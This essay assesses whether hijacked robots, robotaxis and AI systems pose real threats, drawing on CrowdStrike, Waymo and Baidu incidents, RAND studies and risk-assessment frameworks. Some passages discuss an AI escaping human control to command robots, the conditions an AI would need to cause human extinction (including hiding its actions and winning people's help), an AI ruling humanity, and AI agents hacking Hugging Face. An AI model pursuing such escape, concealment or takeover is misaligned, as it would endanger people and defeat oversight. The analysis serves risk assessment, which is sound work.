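In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that was about 1.2 million people. The estimate does not measure how many of them ChatGPT harmed, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. But at that scale, even a rare failure could affect many people.

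If the allegations are true, ChatGPT caused this harm without anyone repurposing it. A lone user may also lack the checks that kept the missile alarms from causing harm. The user has no equivalent of a separate radar to consult, and someone who is deluded or desperate may not ask another person.

Someone could also make a hostile change to a chatbot. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. The company blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Users noticed within hours because the replies were so strange, but they would have been much slower to notice a change that made Grok's medical advice slightly worse.

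## How many machines could be turned at once, and for how long?

The unauthorised change to Grok affected all of its users at once because they all used the same system. Physical machines can also share a weak point, so the number an attacker could turn against people depends on what the machines have in common. The attack's duration depends mostly on the machines' energy supply and on how people respond.

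### How a takeover spreads

The fastest way to turn many machines at once is through the maker's update server. It sends the same software to every device in a fleet, so an attacker who controls it and can get hostile software signed needs to break in only once. The devices then install the software as they connect.

An attacker who doesn't control the update server could still exploit flaws shared by devices that run the same program, but this would be slower because the attacker has to reach each device separately. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) describes Waymo's June 2026 recall, which came after several cars had driven past ramp closures into construction sites. The recall suggests how many cars one software mistake can affect, and a flaw that an attacker could use might be just as widespread.

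The third route is infection from device to device, as with the Unitree robots. Whether an infection grows depends on how many others each infected robot infects in turn. Epidemiologists call this number R, and for robots it is roughly:

R = vulnerable robots met per day × chance of infecting each one × days before someone cleans or disconnects the robot

Suppose an infected humanoid meets another vulnerable one every ten days, has a 50% chance of infecting it and stays infected for ten days. Each infected robot then infects an average of R = 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5 others, so the outbreak dies out. Ten infected robots would lead to about 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20 infections, including the original ten. In a theme park where each robot meets a new one every day, with the same chance of infection and duration, R would be 5, and one robot could lead to 3,125 new infections in the fifth round if there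 were enough robots to infect.

Infections can spread over the internet between devices that are far apart. In 2016 a malicious program called Mirai infected about 600,000 cameras, routers and similar devices, mostly by trying factory-set passwords. Restarting a device removed Mirai, but the program could reinfect it within minutes. Mirai's operators used the devices to knock websites offline, and few of the devices could have hurt anyone.

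### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

An accident in July 2024 was the best test so far of what a bad update can do to millions of machines. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, makes Falcon, a program that monitors customers' computers for attacks. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, the company released a routine update to help Falcon gather data on new attack techniques. An error in the update made Falcon read memory outside its proper limits, which crashed Windows. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected devices at 8.5 million.

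Several things limited the number. The update went only to Windows machines running version 7.11 or later of CrowdStrike's software, according to the company's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, so computers that were off or offline for that whole time never received it.

The 8.5 million affected machines were less than 1% of all Windows machines, yet airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Microsoft says the disruption was so widespread because many organisations that run critical services use CrowdStrike. An attacker could therefore do a lot of harm with a small share of the world's machines if critical services depended on them.

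Withdrawing the update did not repair the computers that had already crashed. Many crashed again each time they started, before they could download the correction. Someone had to restart each one in a special mode and delete the faulty file, as TechTarget reports. If that took 15 minutes per machine, the total would be:

8,500,000 × 0.25 hours ≈ 2.1 million hours of work

CrowdStrike's chief executive said that over 97% of Windows machines running its software were back online by 25 July. If the percentage refers to the machines that crashed, up to 255,000 were still down after six days. Recovery was this quick only because thousands of organisations had their own technicians working at the same time. Most households with a robot have no technician. Hostile software could also block remote repairs, which Makris said was possible with Unitree's robots.

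The accident is weaker evidence about how many machines an attacker could control. A single mistake can crash a computer, but making a robot walk towards someone takes working software for that particular model. An attacker who got into an update server could probably stop far more machines than they could control.

### Robotaxis that stopped together

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request for a person at the company to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in these requests created a backlog. The mobile network was down too, according to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis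 froze* (2026).

Even a slight overload can cause long delays. Suppose the company's staff can answer 40 requests a minute, and the cars send 50. After an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a new one has to wait 15 minutes for an answer. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to tell city officials how many cars each remote worker looks after. Companies that rely on people to supervise robots usually hire only enough of them for ordinary days, which is too few if the whole fleet needs help at once.

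City officials counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it probably misread the count of stoppages as a count of cars. Gioino (2026), in *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch*, puts Waymo's whole San Francisco fleet at 800 to 1,000, so some cars must have stopped more than once.

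Somebody had to go and move a car at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services. One or more delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Some robotaxis blocked others, which Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, considers a reason to manage a fleet as one system. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that the company had failed to manage its operations and that the cars were not at fault.

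A stoppage in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026 is closer to what an attacker might cause, because the fault was in the operator's own system. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) reports that at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go cars stopped, about a tenth of the more than 1,000 it had in the city. It is unclear why the rest kept going. More cars may have stalled in San Francisco, but Wuhan appears to be the largest robotaxi stoppage so far from a single internal fault.

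Some of the Wuhan cars stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Passengers on elevated roads were stuck for up to two hours. They could have opened the doors, but walking across a motorway would have been more dangerous than staying. A few weeks later, China suspended new permits for self-driving cars.

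People can also jam a fleet without hacking it. In San Francisco, a prankster got 50 people to order a Waymo to the same dead-end street at the same moment (Hong, 2026). The cars piled up, and Waymo turned off rides until the next morning. In all these cases the cars stopped and none pursued anyone, so the cases are much stronger evidence that fleets could be used to block roads than that they could be used for mass attacks.

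### Why an attacker would not get every machine

Machines come from many makers, and hostile software written for one product will rarely run on another, so Munroe's assumption that all machines would turn at once is unrealistic. The largest group shown to be exposed in the recent cases, the Shark vacuums, equaled only about 2% of the number of consumer robots sold in 2025.

The largest robot fleets also tend to be made up of weak machines, such as vacuums. Cars are the main exception, though the estimate for cars moving on American roads ranged from zero to about a million.

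Many machines are switched off, parked or in an empty building at any given moment, which would greatly reduce the harm from an attack that took effect immediately. But an attacker could install hostile software that stays inactive until a busy afternoon. The delay would also give machines that were off when the software went out time to connect and receive it.

Staged updates are a better limit. After its accident, CrowdStrike promised to send updates like the faulty one to a small "canary" group first, then to larger groups, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. If the first group had been 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 computers would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Staging works well against mistakes because a crash is obvious, but it is less reliable against an attacker, whose software may behave normally in the first group. An intruder who controls the release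 system could also skip the stages, unless a separate system enforces them.

The central connection that can spread an attack through a fleet can also help the maker limit it. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo instructed its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. A maker that still controlled its servers could do the same with hijacked cars, unless the hostile software blocked the maker's commands.

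### How long could the machines keep going?

The times below are typical figures for machines that start with a full battery.

| Machine | How long it can run | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Camera drone | Usually under an hour | Go indoors |
| Humanoid | About two hours for Unitree's G1 | Leave the room and lock the door |
| Electric car | About ten hours at 30 mph, with a range of 300 miles | Stay off the road |
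| Robot vacuum | An hour or two at a time, but it recharges itself | Pick it up and unplug the dock |
| Factory arm | Indefinitely, on mains power | Step back and cut the power |

Most of the harm would probably come in the first few minutes, before people understood what was happening and moved away from the machines. People who cannot leave, such as patients in bed or passengers in a moving car, would remain in danger for longer. Switching off a whole district's electricity would stop vacuums and other robots from recharging, but it would also cut off heating and medical equipment, so it would be a poor response to anything short of an emergency.

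A machine with a flat battery cannot chase anyone, but it may still be in the way, which would suit an attacker who wanted to block roads. On 4 July 2026, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in heavy traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco. Several ran out of charge and crews had to tow them away, according to Popa (2026), in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*.

Machines that rebelled against the people who supply them would run short, like Munroe's military drones, unless they could maintain their own power supply and make their own repairs. In another answer, about how long electric lights would stay on if everyone vanished, Munroe reasoned that coal and oil power stations would start shutting down within hours and that the failures would then spread across the major grids. Some wind turbines and hydroelectric dams might run for years, but they could not produce spare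 parts.

Today's machines need people even for small tasks. Waymo's robotaxis cannot close their own doors, so the company has paid delivery workers to shut them, Gioino reports. A robot with a worn joint or a punctured tyre would also need human help, since no existing robots can run the mines, factories and repair shops that keep other robots working. A rebellion by existing machines alone would therefore be short. A human attacker with loyal staff could keep a smaller number of machines running for as long as supplies lasted.

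### RAND's claim that robots are "a software update away"

Vermeer and colleagues propose limiting robots' speed, strength and connections. These limits would reduce the harm from an ordinary hack, but the proposals were written with a much larger attack in mind. Vermeer and colleagues warn of the possibility that millions of robots are "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". They argue that robots already outnumber the American soldiers and federal civilian employees who would have to respond, and that many of these robots could share one vulnerability. An adversary state, or an AI system that had escaped human control, might use it to send them all hostile instructions. In this scenario, artificial general intelligence (AGI) would let each robot carry out its instructions intelligently, without a human operator.

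Some of these premises are true of machines in use, while others are assumptions about the future:

| Premise | Does it describe machines in use? |
|---|---|
| Millions of robots are in use, counting drones and self-driving vehicles | Yes |
| Outsiders can take control of some of them | Yes, researchers have done so with several models |
| One flaw can expose a large number at once | Yes, most clearly with vacuums |
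| Many robots move freely, have skilful hands and could run an AGI model on board | No, this assumes robots not yet deployed |
| AGI can hack and coordinate robots of many kinds | No, this assumes AGI |

The number of robots is less alarming than it sounds because it combines machines with very different abilities. Vermeer and colleagues based it on market figures for mobile robots, self-driving vehicles and drones. They acknowledge that a hacked Roomba could do much less harm than a hacked humanoid, and that experts disagree about when AGI will arrive.

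Their most detailed example is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, vehicles and drones carry explosives to the area's fuel tanks, while other vehicles block the motorways and driverless locomotives block the railway. The attack endangers the million people who live or work nearby and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. But new software cannot provide explosives, so the attackers would need people to get and load them, much as armies do with commercial drones. American freight trains also still have drivers. Blocking roads is the most realistic part, since robotaxis have already done that by accident.

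The attack is therefore hypothetical, but one of its assumptions has become more plausible since the paper came out in September 2025. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face showed that AI systems can organise a large hacking attack without AGI. Robots that could make full use of such access are further off. Vermeer and colleagues want governments to act before such robots arrive, arguing that changing robot designs is cheaper while few are in use. This is a sensible argument for cheap precautions, such as separate power cut-offs, even if one doubts that a robot uprising is likely.

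### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND has also tested how officials might respond. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council and advised the president during a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents.

Participants had trouble deciding how to respond without knowing who was responsible. They favoured incompatible actions depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI agent or someone else. A military threat might deter a government, for example, but would be pointless against software that nobody controls, and threatening the wrong government could start a war.

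The machines may stop running before investigators can identify the attacker. First impressions can also be badly wrong, as they were about the size of the Hugging Face attack. But the most urgent measures, such as moving people away, cutting power to the machines and blocking the hostile updates, are the same whoever is responsible.

Many participants thought current capabilities would not be enough. Some considered an effective response nearly impossible if a rogue AI agent really was the cause, because it had already spread through so many systems. They wanted faster analysis of AI and cyberattacks, more resilient infrastructure and a detailed plan written in advance.

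The exercise is useful evidence of what officials would find difficult, but not that such an attack is likely, because RAND chose the scenario, including how far the agents had spread. The difficulty also came mostly from software spreading between computer systems, which don't stop after two hours as a humanoid does.

### Could an AI system kill everyone?

The largest claim, that AI could cause human extinction, goes well beyond hijacked robots. RAND published a study of it in May 2025, and Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains the reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He and his two colleagues asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, and left aside whether it would try to. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

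They considered three methods:

- Nuclear weapons would probably fail, even if an AI system could launch all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. People are too widely scattered, and the smoke would block less sunlight than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs.
- Pathogens were a plausible threat. One that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. A combination of pathogens could perhaps kill nearly everyone it reached, but the AI system would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
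- Geoengineering, meaning deliberate changes to the climate, could make the planet uninhabitable if somebody produced a few hundred million tonnes of certain industrial greenhouse gases. An AI system would have to arrange this without international monitors stopping it.

Vermeer concludes that each scenario would be "immensely challenging" and that none could happen by accident. The study found that an AI system would need four things to succeed: the goal of causing extinction, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide what it was doing, and the ability to carry on without people. But the researchers could not rule out extinction, and Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI system with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

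A published reply argues that this reasoning is too reassuring. The study treats nuclear war as a lesser danger partly because one nuclear winter would probably leave survivors, but those survivors might no longer control their future. An AI system that had taken control of humanity could wait as long as it liked, try several methods, or order some people to make weapons and use them on others. The reply also argues that human researchers cannot foresee every method a much more intelligent system might discover.

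One critic of the reply argued that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that anyone who thinks the study missed a method should describe it. That is a fair request, though attackers sometimes invent methods that defenders have not thought of. The same critic pointed out that RAND had deliberately studied only extinction and had not offered reassurance about nuclear war.

The reply is strongest on the fourth requirement, which is close to Munroe's point about power and repairs. An AI system that ruled people could make them run the power stations and repair the robots until it could manage without them. But it would have to gain that control first, and a sudden attack by existing robots would be a poor way to do so, because the people who charge and repair the machines would have strong reason to stop.

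## What turns a possibility into a threat?

RAND's extinction study considered whether an AI system could kill everyone, but not whether it would try. Intelligence analysts usually use "threat" to mean that someone has the means to cause harm and wants to. A capability threat, such as the hijacked humanoid, requires only the means.

### Capability, intent and opportunity

In 1958 the American political scientist J. David Singer turned this idea into a formula:

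threat perception = estimated capability × estimated intent

Greenhough's *The origin of threat assessment* identifies Singer's paper as the apparent source of the formula, though British and American intelligence agencies were already thinking in those terms. Because the formula multiplies its two factors, the threat is zero if either is zero. Richard Betts, another political scientist, observed in 1998 that Britain and France could destroy dozens of American cities, but US warning officers spent no time worrying about it because neither country wanted to.

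Both factors have to be estimated, and intent is usually harder. In Oslo, Ruter could test what Yutong's connection to the buses made possible, but not whether the company, or a government giving it orders, would ever want to stop one.

Singer was writing about states. Analysts know which states exist, but they often don't know which hackers or terrorists do. In 2007 Jonathan Evans, the head of MI5, Britain's domestic intelligence agency, thought the agency knew of about half the people who posed a terrorist threat. Nobody can list everyone who might want to hijack a fleet of cars, so an assessment has to rely more on what hijackers could do with the fleet.

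Later analysts added opportunity, meaning a time and place at which the attacker can reach the target. *An ontological analysis of threat and vulnerability* (Little and Rogova, 2006) treats intentions, capabilities and opportunities as the three parts of a threat, and distinguishes viable threats, which have all three, from potential ones. For example, someone who hates a colleague and knows how to attack the colleague's insulin pump has no opportunity until they are within radio range of it.

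Some versions of the formula also include vulnerability, meaning how open the target is to attack. Including it is most useful when the target is specific. An owner can learn more from "the 2020 Leaf is vulnerable through its Bluetooth connection" than from "cars are vulnerable," because the first statement specifies which car is affected and how an attacker might get in.

Sherman Kent, a leading figure in American intelligence analysis during the Cold War, complained that analysts used "capability" to mean any of three things: a feasible course of action, a raw strength or a talent. A factory robot arm has the raw strength to kill, but using it to kill a particular person is not a feasible course of action if that person never goes near it.

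### Risk as three questions

Engineers usually talk about risk, which does not require an enemy. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduce a risk analysis to three questions:

1. What can go wrong?
2. How likely is it?
3. What would the consequences be?

The answer is a list of scenarios, each with a probability and a measure of the damage. Kaplan and Garrick object to the common definition of risk as probability times consequence, because it treats very different dangers as equal. Suppose one attack has a one-in-ten chance of happening each year and would injure one person, while another has a one-in-100,000 chance and would injure 10,000. Both give an average of 0.1 injuries a year:

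0.1 × 1 = 0.00001 × 10,000 = 0.1

A hospital could handle the injury from the first attack without preparation, but 10,000 casualties would overwhelm a whole region. Kaplan and Garrick therefore want to keep the full list rather than reduce it to one number.

"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" distinguishes a hazard, which is a source of danger, from the risk that it will cause harm. The ocean is a hazard, and crossing it is very risky in a rowing boat but not in a large liner. Better safeguards can make a risk as small as anyone likes but never zero. A fence around a factory arm doesn't make the arm any weaker, but it reduces the risk to the people outside.

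Risk also depends on what the observer knows. Kaplan and Garrick mention a man in Los Angeles who saw no risk in reaching into his mailbox because he did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in it. Similarly, before tokay0 published his findings, owners of Shark vacuums had no reason to consider the existing flaw when deciding where to let their vacuums go.

### When the attacker adapts

Security planners often combine the two approaches in a single formula:

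risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

In the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence, threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the three factors are often correlated, that their values are subjective, and that the formula cannot show how best to divide a budget. His most important objection is that attackers adapt to what defenders do.

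A small example with invented numbers shows the problem. A city has two fleets that someone might hijack:

| Fleet | Chance of an attack in a year | Chance that it succeeds | Deaths if it succeeds | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxis | 8% | 50% | 20 | 0.8 |
| Delivery robots | 2% | 50% | 10 | 0.1 |

The city spends its whole security budget on the robotaxis and cuts an attacker's chance of success there to 5%. According to the formula, expected deaths fall from 0.9 a year to 0.18:

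(0.08 × 0.05 × 20) + (0.02 × 0.5 × 10) = 0.18

But attackers who find the robotaxis too difficult may switch to the delivery robots. If all of them do, the chance of an attack on the delivery robots rises to 10%, and the expected deaths are 0.1 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.5. The spending still reduced the risk, but the remaining risk is nearly three times what the formula predicted because attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to defenses by switching targets.

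Attackers may also learn things that defenders do not know. In *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, Brown and Cox (2011) imagine an attacker choosing between plan A, with a 30% chance of success, and plan B, with a 60% chance. Either plan would kill a million people if it succeeded against an undefended target. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts its death toll to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts each toll to 200,000.

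Plan B looks like the obvious one to defend against. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. There is then a 60% chance of a successful attack with B and a 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% chance of a successful attack with A:

| Defence | Expected deaths |
|---|---|
| None | 720,000 |
| Heavy, against B only | 180,000 |
| Light, against both | 144,000 |

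Splitting the defence saves 576,000 lives on average, while defending against the likelier plan saves 540,000. Splitting loses this advantage if the attacker can't learn much beforehand, and the defender may not know whether the attacker can. Brown and Cox therefore recommend choosing the defence that does least badly across the range of what the attacker might know. This is a good argument for safeguards such as weak motors and hard-wired stops, which work whichever flaw the attacker finds.

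Publishing a risk ranking can change what attackers do. They may avoid the attacks that experts rank as most likely, which makes the ranking wrong, or choose those attacks because they are ranked highest, which would make any ranking come true. Cox instead proposes a two-stage model in which the defender works out how an attacker would respond to each possible defence, then picks the defence with the best result.

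### A ladder of evidence

All these formulas need evidence about what an attacker could do. A useful way to judge that evidence is to ask how far a particular harm has got between an idea and a regular occurrence:

| Step | What someone has to show | What may still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Physically possible | The machine or substance could cause the harm | A way to take control or carry out the attack |
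| 2. Shown on a laboratory unit | The attack works on a test unit or simulator | Access that a stranger could get |
| 3. Shown on an unmodified product with realistic access | The attack works on a product as sold, by a route open to an outsider | Anyone who wants to do it |
| 4. Used by a hostile actor | Somebody carried out a real attack | Injuries, or the ability to do it again |
| 5. Used repeatedly with casualties | Several attacks took place, and they hurt people | A reliable estimate of how often it will happen |

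A demonstration reaches step 2 when the attack actually runs, since a calculation from a machine's specifications can miss a safeguard. To reach step 3, researchers have to use access that an outsider could get. Fortify Labs installed software on the BYD pickup by hand and connected a computer to its wiring, so its demonstration reached only step 2. The researchers who attacked the Nissan Leaf got in through Bluetooth, so they reached step 3.

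Step 4 requires good evidence that there was an attacker. An employee's mistake probably caused the incident at the Oldsmar waterworks, which had been a famous example of an attack on a water supply. Step 5 requires a link between the attack and the injuries. Prosecutors in Cologne could not establish one after the attack on the Düsseldorf hospital.

A harm at step 1 or 2 is normally hypothetical, while a harm at step 3 or higher is a capability threat. The evidence does not include intent until step 4.

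Attackers can climb the ladder in secret. Before September 2024, mass injury by exploding pagers would have been on step 1, but attacks that month injured thousands of people in two days. A low position therefore reflects only the public evidence, and a state intelligence service may already be several steps higher.

### Severity scores and records of real attacks

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual measure of a flaw's severity, gives a score from 0 to 10 based on the flaw itself, including how an attacker could reach it and what they could do afterwards. The flaw in Universal Robots' arms scored 9.8. CVSS doesn't estimate whether anyone will use a flaw, although news reports often treat a high score as proof of danger. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days.

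CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities lists flaws that attackers have used or tried to use. According to CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities*, CISA adds a flaw only if it has an official identification number, there is reliable evidence that someone has used it in an attack, and owners can take a clear action in response. Failed attacks count, even those on a decoy computer set up to attract hackers, but scanning for the flaw, researching it or publishing a proof of concept does not.

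Few flaws ever qualify. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, studied flaws published between mid-March and the end of 2025. CISA had already listed 92 of them by 30 days after publication. Of the 38,368 that remained, it listed only 40 over the next 180 days, or about one in 1,000. Martinuz and Ceravolo then asked how many of those 40 a security team would have caught if it had time to examine 5% of the flaws:

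| How the team chooses 1,919 flaws | Later exploited flaws caught, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| At random | 2 on average |
| Highest CVSS scores | 5 |
| Highest EPSS scores | 16 |

CVSS did only slightly better than chance. So many flaws scored exactly 9.8 that the tie-breaking rule filled 1,678 of the 1,919 places on the CVSS list. EPSS did better than CVSS on the 40 flaws from 2025, but 21 of them were on neither list. In a group of 11 flaws from early 2026, the EPSS list included 3 and the CVSS list included 4.

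Other research found many false alarms and missed warnings. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) cites a finding that over 80% of the flaws that one part of CVSS had marked as likely targets were never exploited. EPSS tends instead to underrate flaws that attackers do exploit. According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), fewer than 20% of exploited flaws had received an EPSS estimate above 50% before CISA listed them.

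In June 2026 CISA changed its rules for US federal agencies, telling them to fix flaws according to real-world risk rather than CVSS severity (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*). It lists four considerations: whether the affected system is exposed, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can automate the attack, and how much control the flaw gives them. Agencies have three days to fix a flaw that meets all four, according to CyberScoop.

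The catalogue is growing quickly. It had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, 245 of them added that year, according to heise online's *CISA catalog of attacked vulnerabilities grew by 20 percent in 2025*. 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines* gives a total of 1,814 by early December 2026, which is 330 more than eleven months earlier.

An entry in the catalogue shows that someone attacked a piece of software, perhaps unsuccessfully, but not that the attack moved a motor or hurt anyone. The requirement for a clear remedy could also exclude some robot flaws, since only about half of those on record have a confirmed fix. A robot's absence from the catalogue is therefore weak evidence that nobody has attacked it.

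### Where each kind of machine stands

The table takes one harm for each kind of machine and gives the highest step that the public evidence supports.

| Machine | Harm | Step | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-discovery software | Poisoning with a newly designed molecule | 1 | The software listed molecules, but its researchers made none |
| Nuclear warning system | A false alarm planted by an outsider | 1 | Faults have caused false alarms, but nobody has shown a way in |
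| Collaborative arm | A blow after an attacker removes its limits | 2 | Researchers developed the attack on a simulator |
| Humanoid | A blow to someone in the same room | 3 | A hacker made a commercial robot rush at a reporter |
| Car | A sudden swerve | 3 | Researchers turned a moving Leaf's steering wheel over the internet |
| Insulin pump | An overdose | 3 | A researcher made a commercial pump empty its reservoir |
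| Robot vacuum | Harassment at home | 4 | Somebody hijacked vacuums and shouted abuse through them |
| Power grid | A blackout | 4 | Attackers cut off power in Ukraine twice, with no known deaths |
| Hospital computers | Delayed treatment | 5 | Ransomware attacks are common, and deaths rise during them |
| Camera drone with explosives | Blast injuries | 5 | Such drones kill hundreds of civilians a year in Ukraine |

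The steps measure the strength of the evidence, not the size of the danger. A robot vacuum is on a higher step than a car, though the car could do far more damage, and the most destructive possibility in the table is on step 1.

The result also depends on how precisely someone states the harm. The drones on step 5 needed explosives, and their owners did not have to hack them. An ordinary camera drone with only its software changed would be no higher than step 3. Good evidence that drones kill people can make the claim that hackers can turn drones into killers sound more certain than it is.

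### Should anyone act before an attack happens?

It is easy to agree on protection against harms at step 5, but people disagree about steps 1 to 3, when nobody has attacked yet.

The security writer Bruce Schneier has warned since 2005 against "movie-plot threats," his term for attack scenarios so specific and vivid that people plan around them. His objection resembles Cox's. An attacker can choose another target or method, so money spent on one plot is wasted unless the planners guess right. He prefers to spend on intelligence, investigation and emergency response, which help against many plots. The film *Slaughterbots* and RAND's story of robots carrying explosives to fuel tanks in Los Angeles both have the kind of detail he distrusts.

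A danger can be vivid and still be small. Schneier, in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, quotes an analysis that compares the risk from terrorism outside war zones to the risk from home appliances, which kill about 200 Americans a year. According to the analysis, deaths from terrorism in the United States and Canada would have to increase 35-fold to reach one per 100,000 people a year, the level at which risks begin to look unacceptable by established conventions. There are no confirmed deaths from hijacked robots or cars.

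The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that no known computer attack had been an act of war, which he defined as violent, political and a means of forcing an opponent to do something. He classed past attacks as sabotage, espionage or subversion. The hospital deaths since then are consistent with his argument, because the attackers wanted money. But the deaths suggest that helping hospitals to work without their computers may be more useful than preparing for a dramatic cyberwar.

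The main argument for acting early is that there is no record of a rare catastrophe before it happens. Kaplan and Garrick faced a similar problem with nuclear reactors, whose critics worried about accidents that nobody had thought of. They proposed adding an "other" category to the list of scenarios and estimating its probability in the same way as the rest. The evidence always includes the fact that nothing in this category has happened yet, and Bayes' theorem shows how much weight to give that fact.

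Take remote hacking that deliberately crashes a car. Suppose that in 2015, after the Jeep demonstration, someone thought the yearly chance of at least one such crash was equally likely to be 1% or 20%. Eleven years without a known case would have these probabilities:

- if the yearly chance is 1%: 0.99¹¹ ≈ 90%
- if the yearly chance is 20%: 0.8¹¹ ≈ 9%

The probability that 20% is the right figure falls from 50% to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.90), or about 9%. The quiet years are therefore good evidence against a large yearly risk. But they hardly help distinguish a yearly risk of 1% from one of 0.1%, because either would probably produce no events in that time. That difference matters a great deal if the event is a mass attack. The record also comes from years when attackers had much weaker AI tools.

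Another argument for early action is that a capability can outlast a change of intent. Greenhough observes that the Soviet Union's collapse reduced the Cold War threat to zero even though the Soviet weapons remained. But most of those weapons passed to Russia, and in 2022 President Vladimir Putin put the country's nuclear forces on special alert. Intentions can change in a day, and cars last so long that a flaw in their permanent hardware could still be on the road after several changes of government in the country that made them.

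The cost of waiting depends on how easily someone can fix the machine later. Hardware is usually much cheaper to change before production. As a hypothetical example, suppose a separate power cut-off adds $20 to the cost of a humanoid robot at the factory, but $2,000 if a technician installs it afterwards. For 100,000 robots, that is $2 million or $200 million. US transport officials value preventing one death at roughly $13 million when they judge safety rules. By that standard, the factory version is worthwhile if it has about a 15% chance of preventing a single death over the robots' lifetime, while the later version would have to prevent about 15 deaths.

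By contrast, a company can often fix flaws in a cloud service for every customer within hours. A good policy would therefore require general physical safeguards early, even for harms on steps 1 and 2, and delay expensive defences against one particular plot until the evidence is stronger. Schneier's objection applies only weakly to a cut-off that would also stop a robot with an ordinary fault.

### Does a hijacked machine add anything?

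Even a real capability may make little difference if attackers already have an easier way to do the same harm. The marginal risk of a machine is the harm it adds to what people could do without it. In 2016, for example, a man killed 86 people in Nice, France, by driving a rented lorry into a crowd, without having to exploit any flaw in its software.

The marginal risk from a robot that can be hijacked depends on who would use it as well as on how well the hijacking works. Suppose someone who wants to injure a colleague would succeed 80% of the time with a knife and 5% of the time with a hijacked humanoid. If they are willing to use the knife, they would choose it, and the robot adds no risk. If they would never dare to attack face to face, they would attack only with the robot, so it adds a 5% chance of injury.

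One of the main advantages of hijacking a machine is that the attacker doesn't have to be present. This reduces the risk of being caught or killed, and may attract people whom that risk now deters. Using a hijacked machine may also make an attack look like an accident. An overdose from an insulin pump, for example, would arouse less suspicion than a stabbing.

The largest difference from knives and lorries is scale. A person can drive only one lorry at a time, while an intruder in a carmaker's servers might reach thousands of cars at once. Attacks on utilities and hospitals also have no close equivalent among knife and lorry attacks, because one intruder can cut off a service that a whole city uses. On present evidence, marginal risk is highest for connected cars and essential services, and low for a single humanoid robot or factory arm.

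Researchers have measured marginal risk directly for some AI systems. RAND's planning exercise and Active Site's laboratory trial compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. Without the internet-only group, the researchers could have credited the AI with everything the participants achieved. Nobody has run a similar comparison for hijacked robots, and an ethical one would be hard to design.

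### Harm that nobody intends

The Jeep update of 2025 could have caused a collision on a motorway, but Singer's formula does not count a faulty update as a threat, because the maker does not intend to hurt anyone.

Official definitions differ on whether a threat requires intent. *Threat*, an entry in the IADC Lexicon, a drilling-industry glossary, includes one definition that requires an adversary's capability and intent and another that covers any harmful "circumstance or event". O'Reilly's *Threats and Vulnerabilities* defines threats by adversaries' capabilities, intentions and methods. It describes this as consistent with NIST's definition, although the NIST wording it quotes does not mention intent. A faulty update, for example, would be a threat under NIST's wording but not under O'Reilly's.

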